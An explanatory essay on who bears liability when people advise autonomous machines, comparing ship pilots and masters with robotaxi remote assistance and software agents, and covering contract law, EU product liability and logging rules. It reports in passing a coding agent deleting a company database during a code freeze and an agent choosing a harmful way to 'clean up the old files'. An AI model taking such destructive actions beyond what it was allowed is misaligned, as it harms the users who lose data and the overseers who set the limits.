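Ships have relied for centuries on pilots, advisers with local knowledge who come aboard to guide large ships into difficult harbours. The ship's master remains in command, and the traditional log entry is "to master's orders and pilot's advice". A 2003 resolution of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, says that the pilot's presence doesn't relieve the master of responsibility for the ship's safety.

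In practice, pilots do much more than advise. They commonly give steering and engine orders directly to the crew, and the master steps in only if something seems wrong. British law defines a pilot as someone who does not belong to the ship but has "the conduct" of it, and in the Panama Canal the pilot has control of the ship's navigation. A master who doesn't know the currents will usually find it hard to challenge a pilot who does, and a self-driving car that requests human help is in much the same position.

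Despite this confusion, the law gives victims a practical way to get compensation. Under Britain's Pilotage Act 1987, the shipowner remains liable for damage even where the law required the ship to take a pilot, and the pilot's liability is limited to £1,000 plus the fee for the job. American courts have allowed claims against the ship itself since a Supreme Court decision in the 1860s about *The China*, a steamer with a compulsory pilot aboard.

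Criminal law can be much harsher on the adviser. In November 2007, the container ship *Cosco Busan* left Oakland in thick fog, hit the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and spilled more than 50,000 gallons of fuel oil. The NTSB found that medication had impaired the pilot, that he and the master had communicated badly, and that the master had failed to supervise him effectively. The pilot went to prison for ten months. The company that managed the ship pleaded guilty and paid $10 million, but the master, who was formally in command, faced no charges.

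Robotaxi companies could reasonably copy the compensation rule, under which the victim claims from the ship's owner and doesn't need to work out what the pilot and the master said to each other. But they can't copy the idea that command stays aboard, because a car's software can question advice, as a master can question a pilot, but it can't lose a licence or go to prison as a master can. The company therefore has to take the master's place when someone asks who was in command.

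### When the user gave the instruction

The person who advises a software agent is usually a customer of the company that provides it, not an employee. That makes it easier for the company to say that the user caused the harm, especially if its terms of service make users responsible for what they ask the agent to do.

American contract law has dealt with simpler automated agents for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract without any person reviewing the contract. Its official commentary treats the software as its user's tool. If a shopping agent orders ten printers because its user wrote an unclear message, the user will probably have to pay for them, unless the seller accepts a return or should have noticed an obvious mistake.

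This rule protects sellers, who can't see what the user told the agent. It was much easier to justify when programs did only what somebody had specified in advance. A modern agent can misread a clear instruction, and the user then bears the loss from a mistake that the developer was better able to prevent. The user may have a claim against the developer, but the contract between them often limits it.

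Companies can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. A California law in force since January 2026 also stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

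The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives consumers stronger protection. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses.

The directive covers lost data only if it was not for professional use. It would help someone whose agent deleted family photographs, but not a business owner like Jason Lemkin, whose coding agent deleted a company database during a freeze. He would have to rely mainly on his contract with Replit. American courts also tend to leave purely financial losses between a business and its supplier to their contract, so a similar user in the United States may have little else to rely on.

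Approval prompts could make it easier to blame the user, because the developer can produce a log showing that the user clicked "approve" before the agent ran a harmful command. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a click is weak evidence that the user understood it. A court that treated every click as informed consent would make the user Elish's crumple zone, blamed for harm they had little control over. It would be fairer to ask what the prompt showed, how many other prompts the user had seen that day, and whether the developer could have blocked the command automatically.

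Users should still answer for instructions they understood. Someone who tells an agent to break into a competitor's account is responsible if it does, and so is someone who switches off every safeguard to save time and then runs the agent on a customer's live system. Responsibility is harder to assign when a user gives an instruction like "clean up the old files", meaning something harmless, and the agent chooses a harmful way to do it. No statute settles how to divide the blame in that case, and very few court decisions address it.

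### Records of who decided what

Without a record of the exchange, an investigator can't tell the first version of the school bus case from the second. California requires automated cars to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must preserve it for three years. But this applies only to collisions in autonomous mode. It wouldn't cover a car that passed a school bus without touching anything, and it may not cover a crash under a remote driver. Even after a collision, 30 seconds of data might not go back as far as the car's question. Neither of California's two sets of rules specifically requires keeping the question and the answer.

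European law has stricter recording requirements. The EU regulation requires automated vehicles to record requests to the remote operator and the operator's inputs. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the car's keeper to store the commands and information sent to the car from outside, the times at which someone approved an alternative manoeuvre, and the network delay. The keeper must store this data whenever the technical supervisor intervenes, and after accidents and near misses. In Germany, a wrong answer about a red light would therefore leave a record even if nobody was hurt.

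The law rarely requires software agents to keep logs. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in systems it classes as high-risk, but an ordinary coding or shopping agent usually falls outside that category. Many agents keep a history of their commands anyway, though it may have gaps where a person took over, for example to log in.

The same few facts would settle most disputes about either kind of machine:

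| What an investigator needs to know | Record from a robotaxi | Record from a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine had detected | Its detections and confidence before the question | The files, pages and messages it had read |
| What the person saw | The video as displayed, including any delay | The exact text of the question or prompt |
| What the person decided | The answer, its time and a code for the worker | The instruction, approval or refusal, with its time |
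| Whether anything checked the decision | The result of the car's own safety check | The rule, sandbox or second model that allowed the action |
| Who executed the action | The source of each steering and braking command | Which commands came from the agent and which from the user |

A company could also use these records to replay the incident in simulation with a different answer. If the car stays behind the bus when the assistant says "Yes" and passes it when the assistant says "No", the answer decided the outcome. If the car passes the bus either way, the assistant's mistake made no difference and the fault is in the software.

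The company shouldn't be the only one with access to the recording. A regulator that can demand the original doesn't have to rely on the part the company chooses to show. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023, the DMV withdrew the company's permit over claims that Cruise had paused the video before the dragging. The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes the episode when explaining how the DMV came to want stronger powers.

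Detailed records can harm the people in them. A company could use the logs to punish a human assistant for every slow or mistaken answer, and a software agent's history may contain passwords and private messages. Replacing the assistant's name with a code, and revealing the name only in a serious investigation, would reduce the risk of unfair punishment. To protect private information, a log can record that a person took over and for how long, but not what they typed.
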